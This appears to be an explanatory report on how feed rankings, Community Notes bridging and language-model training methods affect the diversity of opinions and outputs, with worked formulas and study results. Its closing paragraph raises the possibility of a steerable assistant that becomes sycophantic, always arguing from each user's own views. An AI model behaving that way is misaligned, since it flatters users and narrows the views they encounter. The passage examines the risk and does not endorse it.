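Provocative people may attract more downvotes and post more whether or not they are downvoted. To account for this, the researchers compared drops in karma, Reddit's public reputation score, that were the same size but not equally easy to notice. For example, a fall from 101 to 99 stands out more than a fall from 102 to 100 because it changes the first digit.

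After a noticeable drop in karma, users posted more until it recovered. They also kept commenting in the communities that had downvoted them. When an intensely worded comment's score fell below zero, its author tended to use milder language the next time they mentioned the topic. The University of Michigan's *Tuning the tension* adds that positive feedback had no equivalent moderating effect.

Downvotes therefore kept people in the conversation but may have made them sound more alike. The researchers ask whether a site where everyone moves towards moderate opinions would itself be an echo chamber. A milder tone need not mean a different opinion, since people can make the same argument more politely. However, the analysis of tone leaves out anyone who never mentioned the topic again, and some of them may have dropped it because of the downvotes.

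In *Fewer Reviews but Better Content*, Yu, Yin and Khern-am-nuai (2026) studied the opposite change, the removal of downvotes from a restaurant review site. People wrote fewer reviews, which fits the Reddit result, but the reviews improved. The researchers think the remaining reviewers wanted to stand out. If so, their reviews may also have become more distinctive, but better reviews are not necessarily more varied.

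### Scores for something other than popularity

A platform could also show a quality score beside the popularity score. In *Beyond Likes*, Wu and Zhao (2025) gave 496 people four real Reddit comments on subjects such as immigration and military spending, and asked which one they would most like to post. GPT-4o had scored the comments by principles from positive psychology, such as kindness and support for others' well-being. In each set, two comments were popular but scored low, and two were less popular but scored high.

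| Scores shown | Participants who chose a comment that GPT-4o favoured (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 67.2 |
| Popularity only | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o's score only | 83.5 |
| Both | 68.5 |

Adding GPT-4o's score to the popularity score moved people towards the comments GPT-4o favoured, but only back to about where they were when they saw no scores. A platform could apparently get much the same result by hiding the popularity score.

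Choices were less varied when participants saw only GPT-4o's quality score. If we treat the comments as two kinds, popular and GPT-4o-favoured, the effective number of kinds was 1.9 with no scores, 2.0 with popularity scores and 1.6 with GPT-4o's score alone. This is a crude measure, and participants chose from ready-made comments instead of writing their own. But the result illustrates the general risk that a single official standard of good expression gives everyone the same target.

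Customers' reviews became more diverse after Amazon put AI-written summaries of earlier reviews on its product pages, according to a working paper by Yi Su and colleagues, whose abstract appears in Lewis's *Selling Advice* (2026). The effect was strongest for products with widely differing ratings or short descriptions. The researchers think the summaries saved customers the effort of reading old reviews, which left them freer to describe their own experiences. Unlike a like count, a summary shows people what others have already said, so it can help them avoid repeating it.

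### Re-ranking for variety

Recommender systems can also correct for sameness after they have scored the available items. A common method, maximal marginal relevance, fills a list one place at a time. For each remaining item, it calculates

score = w × relevance − (1 − w) × similarity to the most similar item already chosen

and adds the item with the highest score. The number w, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance matters compared with variety.

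Suppose a news app has room for two of three articles. Article A is a football report with a relevance of 0.9, B is another report on the same match with a relevance of 0.85, and C is an article about cooking with a relevance of 0.6. A and B have a similarity of 0.9, while A and C have a similarity of 0.1. The app chooses A first. With w at 0.7, the scores for the second place are

B: 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.325

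C: 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.39

The app therefore shows A and C, which lowers total relevance from 1.75 to 1.5. With w at 0.9, B would score 0.675 and C 0.53, so the reader would get two reports on the same match.

This method increases individual diversity but not necessarily collective diversity, since every reader may get the same two articles.

### Rewarding creators for moving apart

Re-ranking also leaves creators' work as it is. Eilat and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Performative Recommendation*, argue that a platform should encourage people to create varied content, because creators adapt to whatever raises their scores. In their model, a list of numbers x describes each work, and v describes the average tastes of its potential audience, as the platform estimates them. After the platform updates its estimates, the creator changes the work to

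new x = (v + 2αx) / |v + 2αx|

A higher α penalises changes more, so creators move less. Dividing by the length keeps every x at length 1.

Suppose two restaurants both offer an equal mix of spicy and mild food, so x = (0.71, 0.71) for each. The platform's estimates reward one for spicy food, with v = (1, 0), and the other for mild food, with v = (0, 1). If α is 0.5, their menus become (0.92, 0.38) and (0.38, 0.92) after one round, and their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.71.

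The platform can steer creators in this way because it chooses the estimates. Most systems choose the ones that predict users' tastes most accurately. Eilat and Rosenfeld's method instead maximises

ranking accuracy + λ × diversity after creators respond

where λ is the weight given to diversity.

The method cannot work if two creators have exactly the same potential audience, because they then have the same incentives. If changes also cost nothing, the creators end up with identical work whatever the platform does. But Eilat and Rosenfeld prove that when changes cost nothing and the platform ignores accuracy, one different user in each audience can be enough to make the two works completely dissimilar.

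They tested the method on Yelp data covering 236 users and 1,520 restaurants, with simulated restaurants that adapted over ten rounds. When the platform optimised only for accuracy and restaurants could change easily, the variety within users' top-ten lists fell by about 40 per cent. Maximal marginal relevance helped only slightly. When the researchers let accuracy fall to 0.9, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, their method quickly doubled the original variety. At the same accuracy, a system that encouraged variety without accounting for creators' responses kept only about 80 per cent of the original variety. When the researchers stopped rewarding variety after five rounds, it dropped at once.

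Users get less accurate recommendations in exchange for this variety. The platform also gives creators a deliberately altered picture of what their audience wants, which they may resent if they find out. No real restaurant changed its menu in the experiment. Eilat and Rosenfeld also measured variety within each user's list, not across the whole platform.

### How Community Notes works

X uses bridging-based ranking in Community Notes, a system that lets users write notes correcting or adding context to misleading posts. Contributors rate one another's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X at first published notes that a large enough share of raters found helpful, but in February 2022 it switched to a model that predicts each rating as

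rating = μ + i_rater + i_note + f_rater × f_note

Here μ is the general level of ratings, i_rater is the rater's generosity and i_note is the note's helpfulness regardless of viewpoint. The f terms place raters and notes on a line of viewpoints, which the software works out from who tends to agree with whom. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. To appear publicly, a note needs an i_note of at least 0.40 and an f_note between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass several other checks (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*).

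Suppose μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and f_rater is 1 on the left and −1 on the right. Raters on the left give note A an average of 0.9, and those on the right give it 0.1. Both sides give note B an average of 0.7. If 80% of raters are on the left, A's overall average is 0.74, which is higher than B's. But the model explains much of A's support by viewpoint, so it gives A an i_note of 0.2 and an f_note of 0.4. It gives B an i_note of 0.4 and an f_note of 0. Only B reaches the threshold.

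This example leaves out a penalty that pulls i_note towards zero when a note has few ratings. By Laprevotte's formula, a note with 50 ratings needs them to average about 0.47 after the model subtracts the other terms, while one with 10 ratings needs an average of 0.76. The penalty protects against flukes and small organised groups, but it also holds back good notes. Of 529,847 unpublished notes that passed every other main check, about a third had good enough ratings but too few of them.

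X publishes only about 9 per cent of notes, and they appear an average of 26 hours after the post. By then most of the damage may be done, because a post gets about half its reposts within 6 hours. Meta, which has adopted a similar system, publishes 6 per cent. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note as soon as the evidence from its raters is stronger than that for several notes X has already published. In a test on X's past data, this rule added 35,945 notes. A sample of the raters in the data had found them about as helpful as the notes that only X's system published.

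### Does bridging protect diversity or reward the middle?

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the switch to bridging. Contributors disagreed more often after the switch, with the share of negative interactions between them rising from 32 to 39 per cent, but they split less neatly into two opposing camps. The score on a measure of this division fell from 0.740 to 0.649.

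Bertani and colleagues suggest that contributors marked more notes as unhelpful because this was an easy way to earn the right to write their own. But *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) dates that reward system to September 2022, the last month of Bertani and colleagues' data, so it can explain little of the increase. Bertani and colleagues' study had no comparison group, so other changes on X may also have contributed.

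Under the reward system, contributors gain standing when their ratings match a note's eventual status and lose it when they do not. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that after the system was introduced, the share of raters on the majority side rose from 58.4 to 63.1 per cent, and those on the minority side moved closer to the centre on average. Among 1,202 people active both before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Contributors also wrote relatively fewer notes on controversial subjects.

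Bertani and colleagues see weaker camps as a sign of less partisan judgement, whereas Alimohammadi and colleagues see a similar change as conformity. Ratings alone cannot show which interpretation is right, because someone who stops marking down the other side's notes may have become fairer or may be trying to predict the result. The second possibility is more worrying for diversity, because bridging works only if raters report their own views. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose judgements are consistent, even if they consistently disagree with the majority. Their method predicted ratings better than X's.

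Bridging also depends on which disagreements the model can represent. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) analysed 212.9 million ratings and found that, besides left and right, raters differed along a second dimension, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and major news outlets. If two raters have the same politics but differ in this trust, their agreement on a note bridges a divide that X's model does not record.

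X published 71.5 per cent of the notes that caused the least disagreement along the second line and 11.7 per cent of those that caused the most. These figures cover notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, since their i_note was low even in a model with both lines. Adding a second line would let the system recognise more kinds of agreement but would not by itself get these notes published.

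Bridging can reward opinions that aren't moderate. People on both sides may approve of a note that bluntly corrects a false statistic, even if the correction embarrasses one side. But a note that only one group finds useful will rarely appear. This makes sense for a correction that everyone will see under a post. If the same rule ranked a whole feed, it could push down posts about a minority's concerns, even if that minority valued those posts highly.

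### Field experiments on re-ranked feeds

Researchers can change real feeds without a platform's help by using a browser extension that reorders posts as they load. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment on hostile political posts mentioned earlier, which used this method and appeared in *Science* in 2025. A language model identified posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or support for undemocratic acts. For a week, the extension moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's feeds.

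On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five changes over six months around the 2024 US election, with results for 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. On average, the changes reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 51st percentile. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but about 20 seconds a day more on X, and they reported slightly worse experiences.

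Two of the five changes had statistically significant effects on hostility. One promoted posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion and moved insults and outrage down. The other added articles from 95 credible news sources across the political spectrum, but it also made users' experiences worse. A third change replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. It had no significant effect on hostility and reduced time on X. This change is the closest of the five to the idea behind Community Notes, although it relied on a model's prediction instead of people's actual approval.

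Another experiment reduced the dominance of a few accounts. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, to one of three feed rankings for eight weeks. Compared with a chronological feed, ranking by engagement increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 per cent before the 2024 election and nearly 80 per cent after it. A "diversified extremity" feed, which ranked toxic posts and the most prolific posters lower, showed people less toxic content and outrage than the engagement feed. After the election, its users also enjoyed Bluesky more.

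People with the engagement feed underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, while the diversified feed made people's estimates more accurate. People who misjudge what others approve of may conform to a norm that few hold. However, the engagement feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared during the eight weeks.

All three experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals, so creators had little reason to adapt. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed, because creators would have a reason to make more constructive posts. Such a change could also lead creators to copy whatever style the new ranking favoured. The main results cover attitudes, content and platform use, not the variety of opinions or topics. Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million items that participants saw, so they may be able to measure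 variety too.

### User controls and the Digital Services Act

Platforms could also let people choose what their feeds promote. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a tool that uses language models to let users re-rank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. If users choose different values, their feeds should become less alike, although each person's feed may become narrower. The main weakness is that people have to find and use the controls. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, only about a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

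The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give users some control over recommendations. According to a European Commission statement about the online shop Shein, these platforms must disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems and, for each system, offer at least one easily accessible option that does not rely on profiling. Profiling here means using personal data to predict what someone will like.

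Much of the dispute over this rule concerns how easy the alternative is to find and keep. On 2 October 2025, the District Court of Amsterdam ruled on a case that the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom had brought against Meta. The group objected that Facebook and Instagram made the unprofiled feed hard to find and did not let users choose it permanently. Meta appealed, but changed the design for Dutch users in January 2026, according to the DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026). In a complaint against YouTube, the digital rights network EDRi (2026) argues that the platform's unprofiled option is also counter-intuitive and hard to reach.

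The European Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, when it ordered X to pay €120 million in a case that included deceptive design, as eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* reports. In January 2026 it extended a separate investigation of X to the risks of X's recommender systems. It issued preliminary findings against TikTok in February and Meta in July, according to Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design*. The TikTok and Meta cases both cover highly personalised recommendations and features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, but they concern harm to users' physical and mental well-being, not a loss of variety.

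The rule on profiling does not guarantee variety either, because platforms decide what replaces the profiled feed. A chronological feed of the accounts each user follows would still reflect users' different choices. A list of the most popular posts in a country would also satisfy the rule, but everyone who chose it would see the same posts.

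## Can language models be built to keep their outputs diverse?

A recommender system picks from existing posts, but a language model writes a new answer each time. Users and app developers can change only the request and how software draws each token from the model's probabilities. The company that trains the model can also change the probabilities.

### Sampling more freely

The simplest control is temperature, which changes the probability p of every possible next token before the software draws one:

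new p ∝ p^(1/t)

A temperature of 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged, and higher values make unlikely tokens more common. If three possible tokens have probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 per cent, a temperature of 2 changes these to 59, 26 and 15 per cent.

Raising the temperature also makes nonsense more likely, because temperature acts on one token at a time. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of making no sense, an answer of 200 tokens has an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one that doesn't, and the rest of the answer then builds on the mistake. Slocum and colleagues asked a small Mistral model, trained with DPO, for two-sentence stories about a doctor. At a temperature of 1.4, one story ended in fragments of computer code.

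Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that high temperature does not remove the repetition either. They also found that chat templates, the hidden markers that identify the speaker, constrain what a model writes.

Min-p sampling is designed to make high temperatures usable by discarding the least likely tokens. It keeps a token only if its probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. With the fraction at 0.1, the cut-off is 8 per cent when the most likely token has a probability of 80 per cent, and 2 per cent when that probability is 20 per cent. The model can therefore sample less likely tokens when it is less certain.

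Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling with a temperature of 2 on their open-ended queries. It produced fewer nearly identical answers, but 81 per cent of pairs still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2 per cent were above 0.8. Two different ideas on one subject typically score about 0.7, so the first figure is weak evidence of repetition, but the second suggests that much of it remained.

Schaeffer and colleagues quote Jiang and colleagues as concluding that more general solutions are needed "at the model training level", and object that the failure of one sampling method, min-p, is not evidence that others would fail. They also doubt that min-p increases diversity. A reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's developers found no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality, diversity or the balance between them. Jiang and colleagues also did not test any change to training. In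 another, more cautious version of their paper, they call sampling methods an important part of the solution but object that users have to choose and configure them.

### Asking differently

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested whether the wording of a request matters. They asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, using a plain request and five alternatives. In one alternative, they asked for a metaphor that avoids clichés. In another, they told the model to work out what most language models would say and then choose something else.

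Each alternative wording produced higher measured diversity than the plain request in 80 to 92 per cent of 108 comparisons, which covered the 12 topics, three measures and three scales. With the most effective wordings, the favourite idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 to about 35 per cent.

The new wordings made the favourite idea less common but did not significantly increase the effective number of ideas. They also increased the variety within each model's answers more than the differences between models. The researchers did not test the quality of the new metaphors.

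Zhang and colleagues developed Verbalized Sampling, in which a user asks a model for several answers at once, each with its probability. For example, a user might ask for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, and a program can then pick one of the jokes at random. Users can also ask only for unusual answers, such as those with a probability below 10 per cent.

The idea is that a model tends to give its most likely response to any request, including a request for a set of answers. When asked for one joke, it tells its most likely joke, but when asked to list jokes with probabilities, its most likely list should contain different jokes, ideally in proportions close to those the base model learned. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) cites related evidence that models can often describe a probability distribution accurately but fail to sample from it.

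In one test, a model had to begin a story with the words "Without a goodbye". When prompted directly, it wrote three stories about a woman called Elara who had vanished from her partner's bed. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote about a friend's email, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapsed mid-song.

Across poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling made embedding-based diversity 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as direct requests did. People also compared pairs of texts on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

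| Task | One answer per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list produced nearly all the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. On simple questions, GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers, which covered 92.8 per cent of the possibilities when it was asked for all the answers and 87.2 per cent when it was asked for answers with probabilities. Asking for probabilities may therefore help more with poems and stories than with questions that have a list of short answers.

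Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from the method as smaller ones. The standard version also lowered quality, more so in smaller models. Versions that added an initial reasoning step or spread the request over several turns improved quality in larger models.

### Is the narrowing in the weights?

Sampling and prompting do not change a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so they cannot bring back any alternatives that training has removed from those weights. Karouzos and colleagues' experiment with the Olmo 3 models suggested that the loss of diversity comes from what a model has learned, not from the format of its answers.

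Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a study by Liu in which, after preference training, a model's answers to the same question all meant the same thing for 40 to 79 per cent of questions in the TruthfulQA test. They take this as evidence that the lack of diversity comes from the learned probabilities, not from how software samples from them. But TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, so a model should give the same answer every time to many of its questions.

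The best evidence that alternative outputs survive training comes from Zhang and colleagues' test of Tülu 3. The base model's poems had a diversity score of 45.4 per cent. After DPO, the score was 10.8 per cent for direct requests but about 30 per cent with Verbalized Sampling, about two thirds of the base model's level. Training had made the alternatives unlikely in response to a direct request but had not erased most of them.

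Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right. Training determines a model's default outputs, but a better request can still recover much of the variety. Companies can also add such requests themselves, so users don't need to know about them.

Researchers can also adjust a finished model's weights or internal activity without retraining it, but the gains so far are small. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) tested one method of each kind. On tasks with sentence- or paragraph-length answers, the methods reduced repetition within models by 2.4 to 6.6 per cent and similarity between models by 2.5 to 6.3 per cent.

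### Separating variety from caution

To control variety separately from closeness to the reference model, Slocum and colleagues replace the single setting β with two. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, maximises

average reward + α × H(π) − β × H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the entropy of the new model's answers, so a higher α rewards variety more. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the new model often gives answers that are unlikely under the reference model. If α equals β, the two terms combine into the ordinary KL penalty.

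For a choice between two answers, where a share p of raters prefer answer y, the best possible model is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

Suppose again that 80 per cent of raters prefer A to B, that the reference model is indifferent and that β is 0.1. With α at 0.1, the odds of A are about a million to one, as in ordinary training. They fall to 16 to 1 with α at 0.5, and to 4 to 1 with α at 1, which matches the raters' preferences.

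The formula also shows why too much variety lowers quality. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, it raises the reference model's probabilities to the power of 0.1. If two answers earn the same reward but one is a million times less likely under the reference model, the new model gives that answer only four times less often. Keeping bad answers out then depends mostly on the reward.

The ratio α/β acts as a temperature for whole answers instead of single tokens. It keeps the answers in the same order of probability and only narrows the gaps between them, whereas ordinary temperature can turn a sensible sentence into nonsense one token at a time.

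The researchers trained a small Mistral model with Soft Preference Learning and with DPO, and compared them on all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. Soft Preference Learning balanced quality and diversity better than DPO sampled at higher temperatures in all nine. In six, it also beat every other sampling method they tried, including min-p. Quality still fell at high settings, and the best results came from values of α well below 1.

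Variety also helped with hard mathematics problems when the model could attempt them many times. On the hardest school problems, with 128 attempts each, the more varied model did 10 per cent better than standard DPO and 4 per cent better than DPO with a higher temperature. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

### Rewarding answers that differ

Soft Preference Learning rewards a model for spreading probability over different outputs, even if they are only different wordings of one idea. Other methods compare the model's answers with one another and reward those that differ from the rest.

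Diverse preference optimisation, or DivPO, changes which pairs of answers a model learns from in DPO. Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming. Three are puns on "bug", with quality scores of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.4, and one is about coffee and scores 0.7. Ordinary DPO would use the highest-scoring pun as the preferred answer. DivPO sets a minimum quality, say 0.6, and uses the most unusual answer that reaches it, the coffee joke, as the preferred answer and one of the puns as the rejected answer. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) presents the method as a way to stop models from converging on a few high-reward answers.

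In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build a comparison between answers into reinforcement learning. In their method, DARLING, the model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a separate program identifies which of them mean the same thing. Each answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. The reward is this score multiplied by the answer's quality score. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

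Suppose two of four jokes make the same point. Those two each get a diversity score of 2/3, and the other two each get 1. If the matching jokes have a quality of 0.9 and the others 0.7, training on quality alone would favour the matching jokes. Multiplying quality by diversity gives the matching jokes 0.6 each and the others 0.7, so training favours the unusual ones. An unusual joke with a quality of 0.3 would still get only 0.3, so a joke needs quality as well as difference to be favoured.

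The researchers trained two Llama models on 10,000 real user prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the model won on a test judged by GPT-4o, and the average number of distinct answers it gave when asked the same thing repeatedly:

| Further training | Wins, small model | Distinct answers, small model | Wins, large model | Distinct answers, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
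| None | 31.9 | 5.28 | 44.6 | 2.95 |
| Quality only | 48.7 | 2.08 | 73.3 | 2.31 |
| DivPO | 43.5 | 4.34 | not tested | not tested |
| DARLING | 55.2 | 5.49 | 80.4 | 4.26 |

Training for quality alone reduced the small model's distinct answers by more than half. DivPO kept most of them but won fewer comparisons, while DARLING did best on both measures. Li and colleagues think that rewarding diversity led the model to explore more during training and so find better answers.

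The diversity results look slightly better than they should, because the program that rewarded distinct answers was trained on the same human judgements as the program that counted them. One of the paper's examples also suggests a drawback. A user asked for a single online shop to buy a leather wallet from and said the reasoning was unnecessary. The original large model named Amazon all four times. After DARLING, it named Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but added a long explanation each time.

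In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use varied examples instead of a diversity reward. They fine-tune a model on several different good answers to each prompt, written by several other models, while adding random noise to its internal representation of certain special tokens. The model learns to base the kind of answer it gives on the noise, so new noise leads to a different answer.

On one set of story prompts, this training raised a small Qwen model's diversity score from 30.2 to 41.4, and Verbalized Sampling raised it to 42.1. The training raised the model's quality score, out of 100, from 36.1 to 51.0, while Verbalized Sampling raised it only to 42.3. The main advantage of the training over Verbalized Sampling was therefore better writing rather than more variety.

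### How much variety is right?

All these methods increase diversity, but more is not always better. In a September 2026 study, Skobelev and colleagues used people's own answers as the target for fine-tuning, which corrected both too little variety and too much.

They also prove a limit on how far a model's match rate, the chance that two of its answers to a question agree, can differ from people's. The gap can't exceed

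√KL(people ‖ model)

where KL measures how badly the model predicts people's answers. If two people give the same answer 30 per cent of the time and KL is 0.01, the model's match rate must lie between 20 and 40 per cent.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can make a model's answers less diverse. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, so that any two people's answers match half the time. A sample of ten people might split 7–3 by chance, and if a model copied this split, two of its answers would match 58 per cent of the time. In the survey experiments, one Qwen model began close to the human level, but early in fine-tuning its match rate on an American survey rose to 2.22 times people's before falling again. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models stayed within 10 per cent of the human level on all three surveys.

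These results are encouraging for surveys, where the options are fixed and the target is known. It is less clear whose variety a chatbot should match when it writes a poem, and there are few large collections of human answers to ordinary chatbot requests. Preference optimisation after fine-tuning could also make the answers less varied again.

### From varied wording to varied viewpoints

Pluralistic alignment deals with variety in the viewpoints a model represents. Varied wording doesn't guarantee this, because a model could phrase the same opinion in many ways and still leave out everyone who disagrees. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) builds on a 2024 roadmap by Sorensen and colleagues that distinguishes three forms of pluralism.

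Suppose a survey asks for the best way to reduce income inequality, and 55 per cent of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20 per cent education and training, 15 per cent a universal basic income and 10 per cent lower taxes on the wealthy. An Overton-pluralistic model sets out all the reasonable views in one answer. A steerable model argues for whichever view the user or developer specifies. A distributional model gives one view at a time and, across many conversations, gives each view as often as people hold it.

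These forms affect individual and collective diversity differently. An Overton model shows each user several views, but everyone may read the same summary. Views differ between users of a distributional model, but each user may see only one, and a user who asks once can't tell that the answer was partly chance.

Researchers can test the distributional form against surveys. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes a benchmark that records how people in different countries answered 2,088 questions from two international surveys, giving 28,763 combinations of country and question. *String Seed of Thought* reports that in a similar test by Meister and colleagues, models often missed the target proportions and the answer format affected the results.

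### Do models know when people disagree?

Training can preserve legitimate disagreement only if the reward reflects it. For their Infinity-Chat dataset, Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each example, whereas preference datasets often use only a few. They collected 18,750 ratings of single answers and 12,500 comparisons between two answers. People often disagreed about which answer was better, and for some pairs their choices were spread almost evenly across all the options.

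The researchers then compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four AI judges. The scores matched people's ratings less well when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed strongly. So a reward model may score one of two equally popular answers higher, and training will then amplify a preference that people do not share.

Some of this drop is unavoidable. When all the answers in a group have similar ratings, small random differences make up more of the variation, so even a good judge's scores will correlate less with the ratings. The test also compares the models' scores with the average rating, so it does not show whether models can predict how people's opinions differ.

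Newer datasets record more about who disagrees. PRISM, from which Karouzos and colleagues took their contested questions, contains judgements from about 1,500 people, along with their demographics and values. Community Alignment covers several languages and cultures, according to *MixDPO* (2026), while the widely used Anthropic HH dataset has no demographic labels. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also lists Rushes, a preference dataset made specifically for pluralistic alignment.

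The subjects that preference data covers matter as well as the people who rate it, because a model cannot learn how people differ on subjects its raters never saw. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the HH-RLHF dataset mainly covers factual matters, while Community Alignment has more about morality, relationships and how people see themselves.

A single reward score can't satisfy people who want opposite things from a model. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analysed 1,500 written responses from the PRISM dataset, by people in 75 countries. In 49 per cent of the responses, people asked for truthfulness, but they defined it differently. Respondents also disagreed about how human-like a model should be and whether it should have guardrails.

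### Losing the ability to argue the other side

In October 2026, Dierking and colleagues reported that training a model towards one side can also weaken its ability to adapt when users ask for something different. This matters because a one-sided default might do little harm if users could easily override it. For example, a chatbot that usually suggests recipes with meat can still serve a user who says they are vegan.

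Researchers used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable options that reflected opposite ends of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one end, then tested them on new questions. Sometimes they asked neutrally, and sometimes they told the model which principle to follow.

The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all neutral questions. At the start they followed either principle well when told to, but with more training they chose the trained side even when told to follow the opposite principle. This happened with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF, and on subjects left out of the training. When models answered in their own words, their ability to follow the opposite principle lasted longer but eventually declined too.

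Refusal explained only a small share of the failures. Usually the models could no longer tell which option matched the principle. The researchers then briefly trained the Llama models to recognise the matching option for each principle. The models' success at both recognising and following principles rose from near zero to over 90 per cent, and they mostly kept their trained default. The instructions for the two tasks had similar wording, so these results may overstate how much of the ability returned.

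Commercial models are trained on many goals at once, so they are unlikely to lose as much as models trained on only one side of every question. But the experiment identifies a risk that tests of default answers would miss, and shows that developers may be able to keep a default answer without losing the alternatives.

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to control the default itself. The developer chooses a target for how often each viewpoint should appear, and training penalises departures from it. In theory, the best model then expresses each viewpoint in proportion to

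(share under ordinary training)^(1 − w) × (target share)^w

where w, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the target. If ordinary training would favour one side by 99 to 1 and the target is an even split, the odds fall to about 10 to 1 with w at 0.5 and about 2.5 to 1 with w at 0.8.

In a preliminary test on a small Llama model, the method kept answers about one value on the side with the higher reward, while moving answers about another value closer to the target. In theory, it doesn't change the mix of answers within each viewpoint, so a model could represent both sides fairly and still make the same two arguments every time.

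### What variety costs

Lower quality is the best-measured drawback of increasing diversity, but how much quality falls, if at all, depends on the method. High temperatures reduce it quickly and Soft Preference Learning reduces it more slowly, while DARLING improved it on the tests its developers used. However, AI judges supplied most of these quality scores, and they may share the bias towards familiar text that originally narrowed the models' outputs.

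Variety is riskier in factual answers than in stories because it can introduce errors. Zhang and colleagues report that Verbalized Sampling did not reduce factual accuracy or safety. On 40 questions with many correct answers, such as naming an American state, nearly all the additional answers were correct. But a distributional model could spread errors by design. If 20 per cent of people believe a myth about vaccines, a model that matches public opinion would repeat it in one out of five conversations on the subject. Developers therefore have to decide which questions are open to reasonable disagreement. Dierking and colleagues leave this decision to an AI judge, which can be wrong.

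A steerable model that adopts whatever viewpoint it detects in a user may be hard to distinguish from a sycophantic one. If each person's assistant learned that person's opinions and always argued from them, people could encounter fewer views that differ from their own, even if society as a whole kept its range of views. So far this is more a plausible inference than a measured effect. Conlon and Schwardmann found convergence instead, but their participants talked to a chatbot for only a few minutes, whereas a personal assistant might advise someone for years.
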